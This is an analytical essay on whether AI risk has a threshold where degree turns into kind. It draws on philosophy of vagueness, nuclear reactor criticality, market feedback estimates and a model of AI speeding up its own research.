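# When differences of degree become differences in kind in AI risk arguments

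## What turns a difference of degree into a difference in kind

Arguments about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) often include a *threshold claim*, which is that the risk becomes different in kind, and not merely larger, once some quantity passes a certain level. The quantity might be the skill of a single system, the number of its copies, the speed of AI research, or the share of a society's decisions that machines make. If there is a threshold, the lessons people can learn below it from small accidents and earlier technologies may stop applying above it. If there is no threshold, more capable AI is a bigger version of a familiar problem, and familiar methods such as testing, insurance and regulation might be extended to handle it.

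Threshold claims are easy to find. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the gap between chimpanzees and humans to argue that intelligence has at least one "threshold effect". The essay *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* uses the example of programming, where coding skill improved gradually from one model to the next, but the ability people cared about, automating software work, arrived much more suddenly. Other writers don't appeal to degree at all and hold that AI is unlike anything before it, so history is no guide.

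*But AI is Different*, a forum post of May 2026, attacks that last move through three exchanges. A sceptic first points out that people have kept coerced populations under control for millennia. The reply is that slaves had limited power and broadly human goals, whereas a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would have neither. The sceptic then observes that humans and chimpanzees are not strict optimisers (agents that maximise one thing), and the reply is that enough intelligence will find something to optimise and a way to do it. Finally, the sceptic notes that no company is firing its programmers to buy more computing power, as one might expect if AI were already driving its own improvement. The reply is that a system one step above us would get round the constraints that look binding to us. Each time, the sceptic cites evidence about existing things, and the reply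 appeals to a hypothetical system with whatever powers the reply needs. Anyone can dismiss any base rate (the record of how often things of that sort have happened) in this way. The post calls the premise self-sealing, and blames it for the spread in the probability of disaster, from 0.01 to 0.5, that well-informed people give when looking at the same facts.

That fairly describes a bad habit, but it proves less than the author wants. The post then argues that because scholars with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery and how much the internet added to economic output, armchair predictions about an unprecedented system should be even less reliable. An AI agent called Luci pointed out in a reply that classing AI with past technologies is an armchair prediction too. Luci also concluded that wide uncertainty favours caution, which may be right, but that is advice about acting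 in ignorance and gives no reason to believe in a threshold. Another commenter came closer to the point, arguing that the history of electricity and television is poor evidence on whether AI will automate all mental work, because AI has a much clearer mechanism for doing so than either of those technologies had.

The claim that "this time is different" can be proved wrong if it names a mechanism, because people can check whether the mechanism's parts exist. For example, nuclear engineers aren't accused of special pleading when they say that a reactor behaves differently once each fission sets off, on average, more than one further fission.

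### Degree, kind and a cheap phrase

The philosopher Mortimer Adler studied whether humans differ from other animals in degree or in kind, and his definitions also apply to AI. In *Intellect*, Adler (2020) wrote that two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it, as with two runways of unequal length. They differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, as vertebrates have backbones and invertebrates don't. He called a difference in kind *superficial* if an underlying difference in degree causes it, and *radical* if no such difference explains it. Ice, water and steam differ superficially, because people can walk on ice, swim in water and inhale steam, but all three are the same molecules in different states of motion. Adler believed that the human mind was a radical case, but admitted that he had no safe example of another in nature.

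Judith Economos, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, examined an earlier version of this scheme in *Identity and "The Difference"* (1968). Economos reported one more category from it, the merely *apparent* difference in kind, which is a large difference in degree with no intermediate cases to hand. This category is relevant to AI models because they come out at intervals, with few or no public versions in between. Economos also noticed that calling two things "different in kind" says very little by itself. A man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one. Unless something restricts which properties count, every object differs radically in kind from every other, if only because it occupies a different place. The claim that AI is "different in kind" is therefore trivially true unless someone specifies which property makes it so.

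The word "superficial" is misleading for the category that matters most here, because superficial differences in kind can have serious consequences. Water that freezes in a pipe can burst it, even though ice and water differ only in how their molecules move. Most threshold claims about AI are of this type. They describe a gradual increase that, past some point, produces something new. What determines where that point is?

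### The sorites paradox

An old argument seems to show that there can be no such point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) credits it to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. The name comes from *soros*, Greek for "heap". With sand, it goes like this:

- One grain of sand does not make a heap.
- If one grain does not make a heap, then two grains do not.
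- If two grains do not make a heap, then three grains do not.
- And so on, up to: if 999,999 grains do not make a heap, then a million do not.
- Therefore a million grains of sand do not make a heap.

Each premise looks undeniable on its own, and the only rule of inference is "if A then B; A; therefore B", applied 999,999 times. Yet the conclusion is false. The argument also works in reverse. If a million grains make a heap, then so do 999,999, and repeating this step leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap.

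The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three conditions for the sorites paradox. First, there must be a series of cases ordered along a dimension that determines whether a word applies. Second, neighbouring cases must differ so little that the word seems to have to apply to both or neither. Third, the word must be true of the case at one end of the series and false of the case at the other.

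The word "dangerous", applied to AI systems, seems open to the sorites paradox. We can imagine a series of systems that starts with a spelling checker, each trained with 0.1% more computing power than the one before. The spelling checker can't cause a catastrophe, but we'll assume for the sake of argument that some system far along the series could. It seems that if one system can't cause a catastrophe, a system with 0.1% more computing power can't either. After about 13,800 steps, computing power has grown a millionfold, yet repeating this reasoning still leads to the conclusion that the system isn't dangerous, as it would after any number of steps. If we start from the dangerous system and work backward, the same reasoning leads to the conclusion that the spelling checker is dangerous.

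Nobody reasons in 13,800 steps, but people use shorter versions of this argument in everyday life. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington gives the example of an unwelcome task that has to be done, though it never matters whether someone does it today or tomorrow. A company reasons the same way when it clears each new model because it is only slightly more capable than the last one, which did no harm.

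The AI version is weaker than the sand version in one respect, because computing power alone does not determine whether a system is dangerous, whereas the number of grains more or less determines whether there is a heap. Danger also depends on what the system has access to, what it aims at, how many copies are running and who is monitoring it. A series of systems ordered by computing power might therefore switch between safe and dangerous several times.

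More importantly, water can turn solid when it cools from slightly above its freezing point to slightly below it, whereas adding one grain to a pile of sand causes no such change. The premise "if water stays liquid at this temperature, it stays liquid a tenth of a degree lower" is false at one known place, so freezing raises no paradox. The freezing point is a *critical value*, meaning a value at which a system's behaviour changes type and which follows from how the system works. If the danger from AI has a critical value, the sorites argument about it fails at that step for the same reason. The paradox therefore cannot rule out thresholds, but it does show that a clearly safe case and a clearly dangerous one are not enough to infer a threshold between them.

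### What the responses imply for a threshold claim

Where no mechanism supplies a boundary, philosophers still have to explain what is wrong with the argument. The trouble comes from *borderline cases*, where a word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reports wide agreement that a word is vague to the extent that it has such cases. Mahtani's *Vagueness* (2018) lists three accounts of vagueness as among the most popular, and they treat a threshold claim quite differently.

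*Epistemicism* is the view that vague words have sharp boundaries which nobody can locate. Some exact number of grains makes the smallest heap, so one of the premises is simply false, but we cannot know which. On this view, there is also an exact increment at which AI becomes dangerous. But for Timothy Williamson, the view's best-known defender, the way people use a word fixes its boundary, so the line for "dangerous" would move if English speakers used the word differently, whereas the point at which a reactor goes critical does not depend on language. On Williamson's account, a person can know that a word fits a case in a borderline region only if it also fits the cases just beside it. In practice, a developer could then know that a system is safe only if it is some distance short of the line.

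*Supervaluationism* counts a vague sentence as true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise. Fine argues in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* that a sentence is neither true nor false if some of these sharpenings make it true and others make it false. "Some number of grains is the smallest heap" is true, because every sharpening has such a number, even though no particular number is the smallest heap on all of them. "Somewhere along the way AI becomes dangerous" is true for the same reason, but so is the equivalent sentence for any vague word with a clear case at each end. The claim that there must be a threshold somewhere may therefore be true without telling us anything about AI.

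The third account lets truth come in degrees. The mathematician Émile Borel thought questions about heaps "badly put" if they demand a yes or no, and in 1907 proposed replacing the step with a smooth S-shaped curve, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* recounts. Among present-day philosophers, Nicholas Smith has argued that no adequate theory of vagueness can do without such degrees. Suppose "this is not a heap" declines from wholly true to wholly false in a thousand equal steps. On a standard rule, which the logician Jan Łukasiewicz devised, an if-then sentence falls short of full truth only by as much as truth drops between its two halves:

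$$v(p \rightarrow q) = \min\big(1,\; 1 - v(p) + v(q)\big)$$

Here *v* is the degree of truth, from 0 to 1. Every premise is then 0.999 true, which is close enough to true to be accepted. But the shortfalls of 0.001 add up over a thousand premises, so the conclusion is completely false.

On this account, a threshold claim is about steepness, or how much more capability it takes for "this system is dangerous" to go from 0.1 true to 0.9 true. That is a better question than where the line falls, but somebody must justify the numbers, and the boundary between "wholly true" and "very nearly true" looks as arbitrary as the point at which grains of sand become a heap. For risk, an easier way to study steepness is to drop the word "dangerous", plot the probability of a given harm against capability, and ask whether the curve has any unusual features and why.

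### Two opposite errors

One common mistake is to infer that there is no difference because there is no sharp line. An example, or something close to it, appears in the dispute between the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very fast AI progress, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology". Narayanan and Kapoor objected that intelligence, as a comparison between species, is not well defined and does not fit on a one-dimensional scale. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* answers that it may be impossible to say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignores this will make poor predictions about both. Size can also be hard to compare, as with a long, thin snake and a person, but a jumbo jet is still bigger than a human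 being.

This answers the argument from unclear cases, but it doesn't address Narayanan and Kapoor's other point, that the concern should be power over the environment rather than intelligence as such. It also doesn't establish a threshold, and the AI Futures Project doesn't claim that it does. In the group's model, growth is extremely fast but continuous. The group compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is also continuous but too dangerous to ski down.

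The opposite mistake is to infer a sharp line from a clear difference. If one grain is not a heap and a million grains are, then there must be a smallest number that makes one, which seems to suggest that something happens at that number. The German philosopher Hegel made this mistake in *Part One of the Encyclopedia of Philosophical Sciences*, where he wrote that quantity can change for a while without affecting quality, until it reaches a limit and the quality changes with it. His examples include water turning to steam or ice, a donkey that sinks under one ounce too many, and a pile in which "a single additional grain makes a heap of wheat". Water has a boiling point, and a donkey has a maximum load or something close to one, but adding one grain to a pile causes no comparable change.

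In *Dialectics of Nature*, Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, treated the change from degree to kind as a law of nature, and he gave good examples. A platinum wire glows only above a certain current. Two atoms of oxygen make ordinary oxygen and three make ozone. Adding one carbon and two hydrogen atoms to a paraffin produces the next in a series that runs from light gases to heavy solids. But physics or chemistry explains each of these cases, and the general law adds only a name. Engels said the law also holds "at every step" in biology and human history, but he preferred examples from the exact sciences because the quantities there are measurable. He therefore left the law unsupported in the areas where arguments about AI and society would need it.

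In the 1972 essay "More Is Different", the physicist Philip Anderson showed how a difference of degree becomes a difference in kind in particular molecules. Ammonia is a pyramid-shaped molecule that turns itself inside out some thirty billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape but is twice as heavy, and it flips at a tenth of that rate. Nobody has seen the still heavier phosphorus trifluoride flip at a measurable rate, and a sugar molecule of about forty atoms keeps its shape for good. The same laws govern all of these molecules, yet the larger ones have a lasting orientation and ammonia has none. Anderson added that such changes are mathematically sharp only in the limit of infinitely many particles, so any finite system has at least a slight blur.

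The blog series *More Is Different for AI* applies the idea to machine learning. It argues that larger scale has brought qualitative changes before, so people should expect more of them. This induction is reasonable, but it does not show which change is coming or at what scale. Anderson was also wary of stretching the analogy, allowing that there may be no useful parallel between the simplest physical cases and complex biological and cultural ones.

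### Five questions and five verdicts

Hegel's mixed bag suggests what to ask of any threshold claim.

1. What quantity varies? "AI progress" is not a quantity. Computing power, the number of running copies and the share of research that machines do are quantities, at least in principle.
2. What loop or interaction acts on it? In freezing water, molecules attract one another while heat shakes them apart. In an epidemic, infections cause infections, and what matters is the *feedback gain*, the number of units of an effect that one unit produces in the next round. In a heap of sand, nothing relevant to the word "heap" is going on.
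3. Is the critical value derived or chosen? Physicists can work out from the properties of uranium when a chain reaction will sustain itself. No one can work out a speed limit from the properties of cars.
4. What differs on the two sides, and can the change be reversed? Ice melts again when the temperature goes back up. Some systems have *hysteresis*: undoing the cause does not undo the change until the cause has fallen well below the level that triggered it. Others never come back.
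5. Could anyone measure which side we are on? If nobody could, the threshold may still exist, but it cannot serve as a warning, and the person who asserts it is open to the complaint in *But AI is Different*.

The answers lead to one of five verdicts. A threshold claim has a *mechanism* if a loop or interaction acts on the quantity and a critical value follows from how it works, even if no one has yet measured that value in the case at hand. Adler would call this a superficial difference in kind, and it is the strongest verdict a threshold claim can receive. A *steep slope* is a fast but smooth change with no critical value behind it, like Everest. A *stipulated line* is a threshold that a company or lawmaker picks for practical reasons. It fits the philosopher Diana Raffman's account of vague words, in which a competent speaker may stop calling people "old" at any of many equally permissible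 points, and the choice of any one point is arbitrary. Arbitrary lines can still be very useful, and traffic law depends on them.

The verdict *difference in value* applies when the process may be smooth throughout but the outcome matters in a different way. Some philosophers hold, for example, that the death of the last human beings would be far worse than the deaths just before it. Other claims use "different in kind" only for emphasis, and these are a *manner of speaking*. Anderson's essay closes with an example set in 1920s Paris, in which Fitzgerald says that the rich are different from us and Hemingway replies that yes, they have more money.

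More than one verdict can apply to a single claim. A lawmaker may stipulate a threshold where a quantity is changing steeply, and a mechanism may lead to an outcome that also differs in value. The verdicts also do not rank dangers by size, because a mechanism can govern something trivial and a smooth change can still kill everyone.

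## Two systems whose feedback gain has been measured: the nuclear reactor and the futures market

Many threshold claims about AI rest on a loop in which some effect produces more of itself. The critical value of the feedback gain in such a loop is always one, but it can be hard to find out whether a real system is above or below it. Physicists have measured the gain in nuclear reactors to four decimal places since 1942. Researchers with millions of recorded price changes have disagreed since 2013 about whether the gain in the stock-index futures market is roughly 0.7 or roughly 1.

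### The arithmetic of feedback gain

A uranium nucleus that splits releases two or three neutrons. Some escape or end up in other materials, and some split further nuclei, which release more neutrons. The feedback gain of this chain reaction is the average number of neutrons in one generation per neutron in the generation before, which physicists write as *k*. If *k* stays constant, one neutron leads on average to *k*² neutrons after two generations and *kⁿ* after *n* generations.

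To get the total number of neutrons that one neutron leads to, counting itself, we add up the generations:

$$S = 1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots$$

Multiplying every term by *k* gives the same series without its first term, so *kS* = *S* − 1, and therefore

$$S = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

The sum has a limit only if *k* is below one, because otherwise the terms don't shrink. With *k* = 0.5 the total is 2 neutrons, with 0.9 it is 10, and with 0.99 it is 100. A system is *subcritical* if its gain is below one, so that disturbances die out, and *supercritical* if its gain is above one, so that they grow.

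Here is what becomes of one neutron, on average, when the gain is slightly below or slightly above one:

| Generations | *k* = 0.99 | *k* = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 21,000 |

After ten generations, a reaction with *k* = 0.99 is hard to tell apart from one with *k* = 1.01. After a thousand, the first has nearly died out and the second has grown 21,000-fold. When *k* is close to one, *kⁿ* is approximately *e*^(*n*(*k* − 1)), so the two reactions separate clearly only when the number of generations, *n*, approaches 1/|*k* − 1|, which is 100 here.

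Nothing abrupt happens when *k* passes one. It rises smoothly as someone adds uranium, a point that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes when it compares intelligence to a reactor. The outcome after any fixed number of generations also changes smoothly with *k*. The gap between outcomes just below and just above one grows without limit only if the process can run forever, and in practice the fuel runs out or somebody intervenes. A gain of one is therefore a true critical value with a mechanism behind it, but anyone who watches for only a short time will see outcomes change gradually as the gain passes one.

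These figures are averages, and individual chains vary a lot. If the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, a single neutron at *k* = 1.01 has only about a 2% chance of starting a chain that never dies out. Someone could watch a few dozen chains die out in a supercritical system and wrongly conclude that it was subcritical.

A gain below one can still be harmful. Raising *k* from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the total that each neutron produces, from 50 to 100, even though *k* stays below one. If one neutron arrives from outside per generation, the population levels off at that same total, 1/(1 − *k*), when the gain is below one. It climbs by one neutron per generation when the gain is exactly one, and grows exponentially when the gain is higher. The builders of the first reactor could use the levelling-off to find the critical value before they reached it.

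### Chicago Pile-1

The physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues built that reactor, Chicago Pile-1, in October and November 1942. It was a stack of graphite with lumps of uranium and uranium oxide spaced through it. Neutrons leak out through the surface, and a bigger pile loses a smaller share of them, so *k* rose with each layer. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, estimated that an infinitely large pile of the same materials would have an average *k* of about 1.054. At the critical size, leakage lowers *k* to exactly 1.

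The builders didn't want to reach the critical size by accident. Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, and the pile multiplied them. Every night the team left indium foil near the centre, and in the morning they measured its radioactivity. The foil gave 42 counts a minute at 15 layers, 470 at 36, 1,940 at 47 and 12,400 at 54. Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by this count to get a number that would reach zero at the critical size. The number fell from 390 at layer 15 to 9.5 at layer 54, and the curve hit zero at about layer 56.

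A straight line through Fermi's values for layers 15 and 29 would have put the critical point at layer 49. A line through layers 36 and 45 puts it at layer 53, and one through layers 51 and 54 puts it just short of layer 56. The early projections erred on the safe side by predicting criticality too soon.

The team's advance calculations were less accurate. They had planned a roughly complete sphere, and had put up a tent of rubberised balloon cloth so that they could pump out the air if the pile fell short of criticality. The pile became critical with the sphere unfinished because, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the earlier experiments had given values of *k* that were too low. Fermi put the error at about 0.003 or 0.004, which is several times the margin by which the finished pile's *k* exceeded one.

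On 2 December 1942, Fermi's reactor became the first human-made system to cross the critical value of *k*. With all the neutron-absorbing cadmium strips removed, *k* was about 1.0006 and the intensity doubled roughly every minute. *The Curve is Exponential*, an account of that afternoon, reports that the reactor ran for 28 minutes before Fermi called for a control rod to go back in, though Fermi wrote in his own report that an automatic safety device shut it down. The Nuclear Museum gives the output as half a watt, barely enough to light a torch bulb, and reproduces Fermi's later recollection that "no fuses burned, no lights flashed".

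### Delayed neutrons and a second critical value

At *k* = 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 generations. If that took a minute, an average generation lasted about a twentieth of a second, which is surprisingly slow for a nuclear process. The average is this long because some neutrons appear late. *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*, a Los Alamos report, distinguishes *prompt* neutrons, which fission fragments emit almost instantly, from *delayed* neutrons, which appear seconds later. Only a small percentage are delayed, but when *k* is barely above one, the reaction cannot grow without them, so their delay limits how fast it grows.

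This made the pile easy to run by hand. Fermi reported that with a cadmium strip one centimetre from its critical position, the intensity took about four hours to change by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). To hold the power steady, an operator only had to move the strip a centimetre or two occasionally, mostly to compensate for changes in air pressure.

Delayed neutrons also create a second critical value. Suppose a share *β* of neutrons are delayed. Then the gain from prompt neutrons alone is *k*(1 − *β*), and the reaction can grow without waiting once

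$$k(1-\beta) > 1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad k > \frac{1}{1-\beta}$$

If one neutron in a hundred were delayed, to take a round number, prompt neutrons alone would sustain the reaction at a second critical value of about *k* = 1.01. Chicago Pile-1, at *k* = 1.0006, would have been well below this, with a gain of about 0.99 from prompt neutrons alone. Below the second critical value, according to the Los Alamos report, the neutron population of a slightly supercritical reactor doubles in minutes or perhaps seconds. Above it, the population doubles in a small fraction of a second, and the reaction becomes explosive.

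The reaction grows once *k* passes the first critical value, one, and grows too fast for anyone to respond once *k* passes the second. Someone who knew only that *k* was above one would not know whether there was time to respond. Similarly, if AI sped up AI research with a gain above one, we would know little about the pace unless we also knew how long each round took.

### A market that reacts to itself

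Trading programs place orders in response to price changes. Those orders can move the price again, and other programs then respond. The best-studied example of this feedback is the E-mini S&P 500, a futures contract whose value follows an index of large American companies.

On 6 May 2010 this market was part of the flash crash, which Filimonov and Sornette (2012) describe in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt when a large order set off a flurry of algorithmic trading, and the futures price dropped sharply. Traders who hedged across markets spread the fall elsewhere, and some markets lost up to 60%. At the peak, the futures contract's mid-price (halfway between the best offers to buy and to sell) changed 194 times in one second, compared with an average of 1.5 times per second in 2008, a year of financial crisis.

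To separate the market's reactions to itself from its reactions to news, Filimonov and Sornette used a *Hawkes process*, a model that seismologists also apply to earthquakes and their aftershocks. In this model, events arrive from outside at a background rate *μ*, and each event temporarily raises the chance of more:

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + n \sum_{t_i < t} h(t - t_i)$$

Here *λ*(*t*) is the expected rate of events at time *t*, and the *tᵢ* are the times of past events. The function *h* describes how an event's influence is spread over the time after it, and the area under *h* is one. The *branching ratio* *n* is the average number of further events that one event directly triggers, so it is the equivalent of *k* in a reactor.

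The reactor arithmetic also applies to the market. If *n* is steady and below one, each outside event leads on average to 1/(1 − *n*) events in total, including itself. All but the first are triggered, so the triggered share is *n*. A branching ratio of 0.75 means that three quarters of price changes are responses to earlier price changes. The records don't show which price changes were triggered, so researchers have to infer *n* by finding the values of *μ*, *n* and *h* that make the recorded times most probable. Small errors in the estimate matter a great deal when *n* is near one, since an outside event leads to an average of 20 events at *n* = 0.95 and 100 at *n* = 0.99.

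### The dispute over the branching ratio

Filimonov and Sornette analysed 24.3 million mid-price changes from January 1998 to August 2010. They assumed that the influence of each change fades exponentially, and fitted the model separately to windows of 10, 20 and 30 minutes. The branching ratio was about 0.3 until 2000, rose to 0.6 by 2002, and stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. They linked the increase to the growth of algorithmic trading. When they kept the number of price changes in each day but randomized their times, the high branching ratios disappeared, so busier trading alone didn't explain the increase.

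They also proposed using *n* as an alarm. On 27 April 2010, when a rating agency downgraded Greek debt, prices and trading volumes moved about as much as they did in the flash crash of 6 May, but *n* stayed in its normal range. On 6 May, *n* rose from an average of 0.72 to a peak of 0.95, and it was already unusually high 15 minutes earlier. Two days chosen in hindsight can't show how often such an alarm would be false.

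Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, studied the same contract from 1998 to 2011 and found no increase in *n*, which stayed close to one throughout. They used a different method, letting the influence of a price change fade as a power law, whose long tail allows effects days later, and fitting the model to two-month windows instead of half-hour ones.

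They also had an explanation for the earlier result. As computers got faster, reactions that had taken longer than half an hour began to fall inside a half-hour window, so the measured *n* rose although the true *n* had not. To test this, they generated artificial data in which *n* was always exactly one, sped up the reactions over the years as in the real market, and applied the 2012 method. The method produced a branching ratio below one that climbed steadily from 1998, much like the published curve.

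Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, replied with artificial data. They gave each trading day its real number of price changes but made the changes independent, so that the true *n* was zero. They fitted a power-law model to two-month windows, as Hardiman and colleagues had done, and the estimated *n* stayed around one for almost the whole period. Events bunch together because some days are busier than others, and the fitting procedure treats the bunching as triggering. Standard tests of fit did not reveal the error.

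They found several other ways to get a branching ratio near one by mistake. When the true ratio was 0.7, making just 0.17% of the gaps between events extremely long brought a power-law fit close to one. Exchanges send price updates in bundles, and assigning the wrong times within a bundle produced an apparent ratio of 0.86 from independent events. News can also inflate the estimate. On 18 September 2007 the US Federal Reserve cut its interest rate further than investors expected, and trading spiked at once. The cause was plainly outside the market, but Hardiman and colleagues' correction for daily patterns would count much of that spike as the market reacting to itself.

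Each side had shown that the other's method can produce the other's answer from data in which that answer is false. Neither demonstration establishes the true value for the real market. Hardiman and colleagues agreed with the other side that triggering within half an hour had increased. The two sides disagreed about the effects that arrive hours or days later, which determine whether the total reaches one.

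Hardiman and Bouchaud then tried a method that doesn't require specifying how influence fades. *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014) compares the variance of the number of events per window with the mean. The two are equal when events are independent and occur at a constant rate, and triggering raises the variance above the mean. According to the survey *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), this method also gave a branching ratio close to one for the futures market. But a mixture of quiet and busy days also raises the variance, so the objection about changing conditions still applies.

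Fermi could have settled a dispute like this by moving a cadmium strip and watching the neutron counters, but researchers cannot stop the news to see whether trading dies down without it.

### Newer attempts

Work from 2026 suggests that the difficulty goes deeper than the choice of method. Herrera-Marín (2026), in *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory*, proved a limit that applies to every possible method. An event that an old event triggers after a very long delay looks almost exactly like a fresh arrival from outside, so a finite record can't reliably separate the two. If the tail of the influence function has exponent *γ*, between 0 and 1, the worst-case error shrinks with the length of the record *T* no faster than

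$$T^{-\gamma/(2\gamma+1)}$$

In ordinary statistical problems, halving the error takes four times as much data. Hardiman and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.15 for delays up to roughly 15 minutes and 0.45 for longer ones. Halving the error takes about 19 times as much data at 0.45 and about 400 times as much at 0.15. Starting from fourteen years of trading data, even at 0.45 this would require more than 250 years of data, and the market would have to keep working in the same way throughout.

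It is also unclear what counts as an event. Lee (2026), in *Event definition and the branching ratio*, examined eight heavily traded American stocks in a feed that combines quotes from more than a dozen exchanges. When a price rises by a cent, one exchange's new buying price often reaches the feed a fraction of a millisecond before another exchange's new selling price. The feed then records two changes where the price moved once, and a Hawkes fit counts the second as a response to the first. Fits to the raw feed showed about three times as much triggering within one second as fits to cleaned data. Even with cleaned data, the branching ratio still depended on how finely Lee let the background rate vary. Lee recommends reporting the triggering within one second and within ten seconds, which the data determine much more precisely.

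Researchers still interpret values near one in opposite ways. *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026) finds an electricity market close to critical in both calm and stressed periods, and interprets this as a sign of fragility. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), which studies data from the exchange where the E-mini trades, advises that an estimate of exactly one from real data should be read as a sign of changing conditions, a badly chosen model or a numerical problem rather than a critical market.

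A more worrying cause of false readings near one is a branching ratio that temporarily rises above one. In *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, Sornette (2026) simulated systems whose branching ratio was usually 0.65 but jumped to 1.35 for eight times the typical delay between an event and its effects. A model that assumed a constant ratio gave a median estimate of 0.96, although the average over time was 0.79. An analyst would conclude that the system always stays just below the critical value, when it is usually well below and occasionally far above. Such episodes are mathematically possible because a supercritical Hawkes process of the ordinary kind grows exponentially but stays finite over any finite time, and it can become subcritical again.

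Small excursions above one are very hard to detect. Sornette calculates that a 50% chance of detecting a branching ratio (*n*) of 1.05 requires about 2,000 events during the episode, and a ratio of 1.03 about 6,000. At the 2008 average of 890 price changes every ten minutes, the futures market would have to stay at 1.05 for more than twenty minutes to give that chance. Failing to detect an episode is therefore weak evidence that none occurred. It is easier to establish that activity is feeding its own growth, and so that *n* is above one, than to estimate how far above one it is.

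The 2015 MERS outbreak in South Korea shows how late evidence of a change in gain can arrive. Sornette analysed 135 cases by the date symptoms began. With the gain assumed constant, the estimate was 1.77 new infections per patient, which would mean the outbreak was out of control throughout. When Sornette let the gain vary over time, the estimate was about 3.9 for patients who fell ill between 17 and 27 May, and far below one for those who fell ill from 28 May onward. Daily cases still rose until 1 June, because a patient's infections took nearly two weeks, on average, to show up as new patients. The indicator that epidemiologists usually watch did not fall below one until 13 June.

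## AI that speeds up AI research

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design an even better one, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

To conclude that there would be an explosion, Good also had to assume that improvements don't shrink too fast as the easy ones run out. Suppose every machine designs a better successor, but each improvement is half the size of the one before. The machines then get better forever, but the total improvement never reaches twice the first one.

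Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues make the same criticism in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They note that in industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort because ideas become harder to find. Software might be different, but someone has to show that it is. They replace Good's "unquestionably" with a number that AI companies could in principle measure.

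### When progress speeds itself up

The number combines several *elasticities*, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another. The loop starts with algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a developer needs less computing power ("compute") to train a model to a given level. For example, the compute needed to match OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026.

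Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, while the number of researchers and chips stays the same. Then:

1. AI capabilities rise by some percentage, which depends on the elasticity of capabilities to algorithms, *ε*₁.
2. More capable AI adds to research effort, by *ε*₂ percent for each percent of capability.
3. More research effort brings faster discovery of new algorithms, by *ε*₃ percent for each percent of effort.
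4. Separately, having better algorithms makes the next discovery easier or harder. This direct effect is *ε*₀.

The total effect on the pace of discovery is

$$E = \varepsilon_0 + \varepsilon_1 \varepsilon_2 \varepsilon_3$$

The critical value of *E* is one because, when algorithms are 1% better, discoveries must add 1% more per month to keep the percentage growth rate constant. If *E* is above one, the growth rate rises with every improvement, which Cunningham and colleagues call a *self-sustaining acceleration*. If *E* is below one, the growth rate falls unless people keep adding researchers and chips.

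Progress continues in a loop below the critical value, whereas a subcritical chain reaction dies out, but each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes longer than the last by a factor of 2^(1 − *E*). At *E* = 0.9 each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before, and at *E* = 1.1 it takes about 7% less time. After ten doublings, the next one takes twice as long as the first at *E* = 0.9 and half as long at *E* = 1.1. If *E* stayed at 1.1 forever, the shrinking doubling times would add up to a finite time, after which algorithmic efficiency would be infinite, but no real *E* stays constant that long.

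Provided *ε*₀ is below one, we can rearrange the condition *E* > 1 into a product of three terms:

$$\frac{\varepsilon_3}{1-\varepsilon_0} \times \varepsilon_2 \times \varepsilon_1 > 1$$

The fraction is the *return to research*, which measures how much algorithmic progress a given increase in effort produces, allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The whole product is the feedback gain around the loop, and its critical value is 1, the same as for *k* in a reactor.

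### Fifteen percent per point

Cunningham and colleagues then filled in the numbers, warning that the result is very rough. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year, which gives a return to research of about 1. They measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A tenfold increase in training compute has added about 15 ECI points, which gives *ε*₁ ≈ 6.5 in their units. They assumed that better algorithms raise the index just as more compute does.

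That leaves *ε*₂, the extra research effort from one more ECI point. The condition becomes

$$1 \times \varepsilon_2 \times 6.5 > 1, \quad \text{so} \quad \varepsilon_2 > 0.15$$

Each point therefore has to increase research effort by about 15%. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

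Nobody has measured that, so Cunningham and colleagues used a longer comparison. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold uplift. A fourfold uplift over 16 points is ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point. The gain around the loop is then about 0.56, well below one. The authors think the fourfold figure is too high, which would make the gain even lower, but they also think the return per point has been rising.

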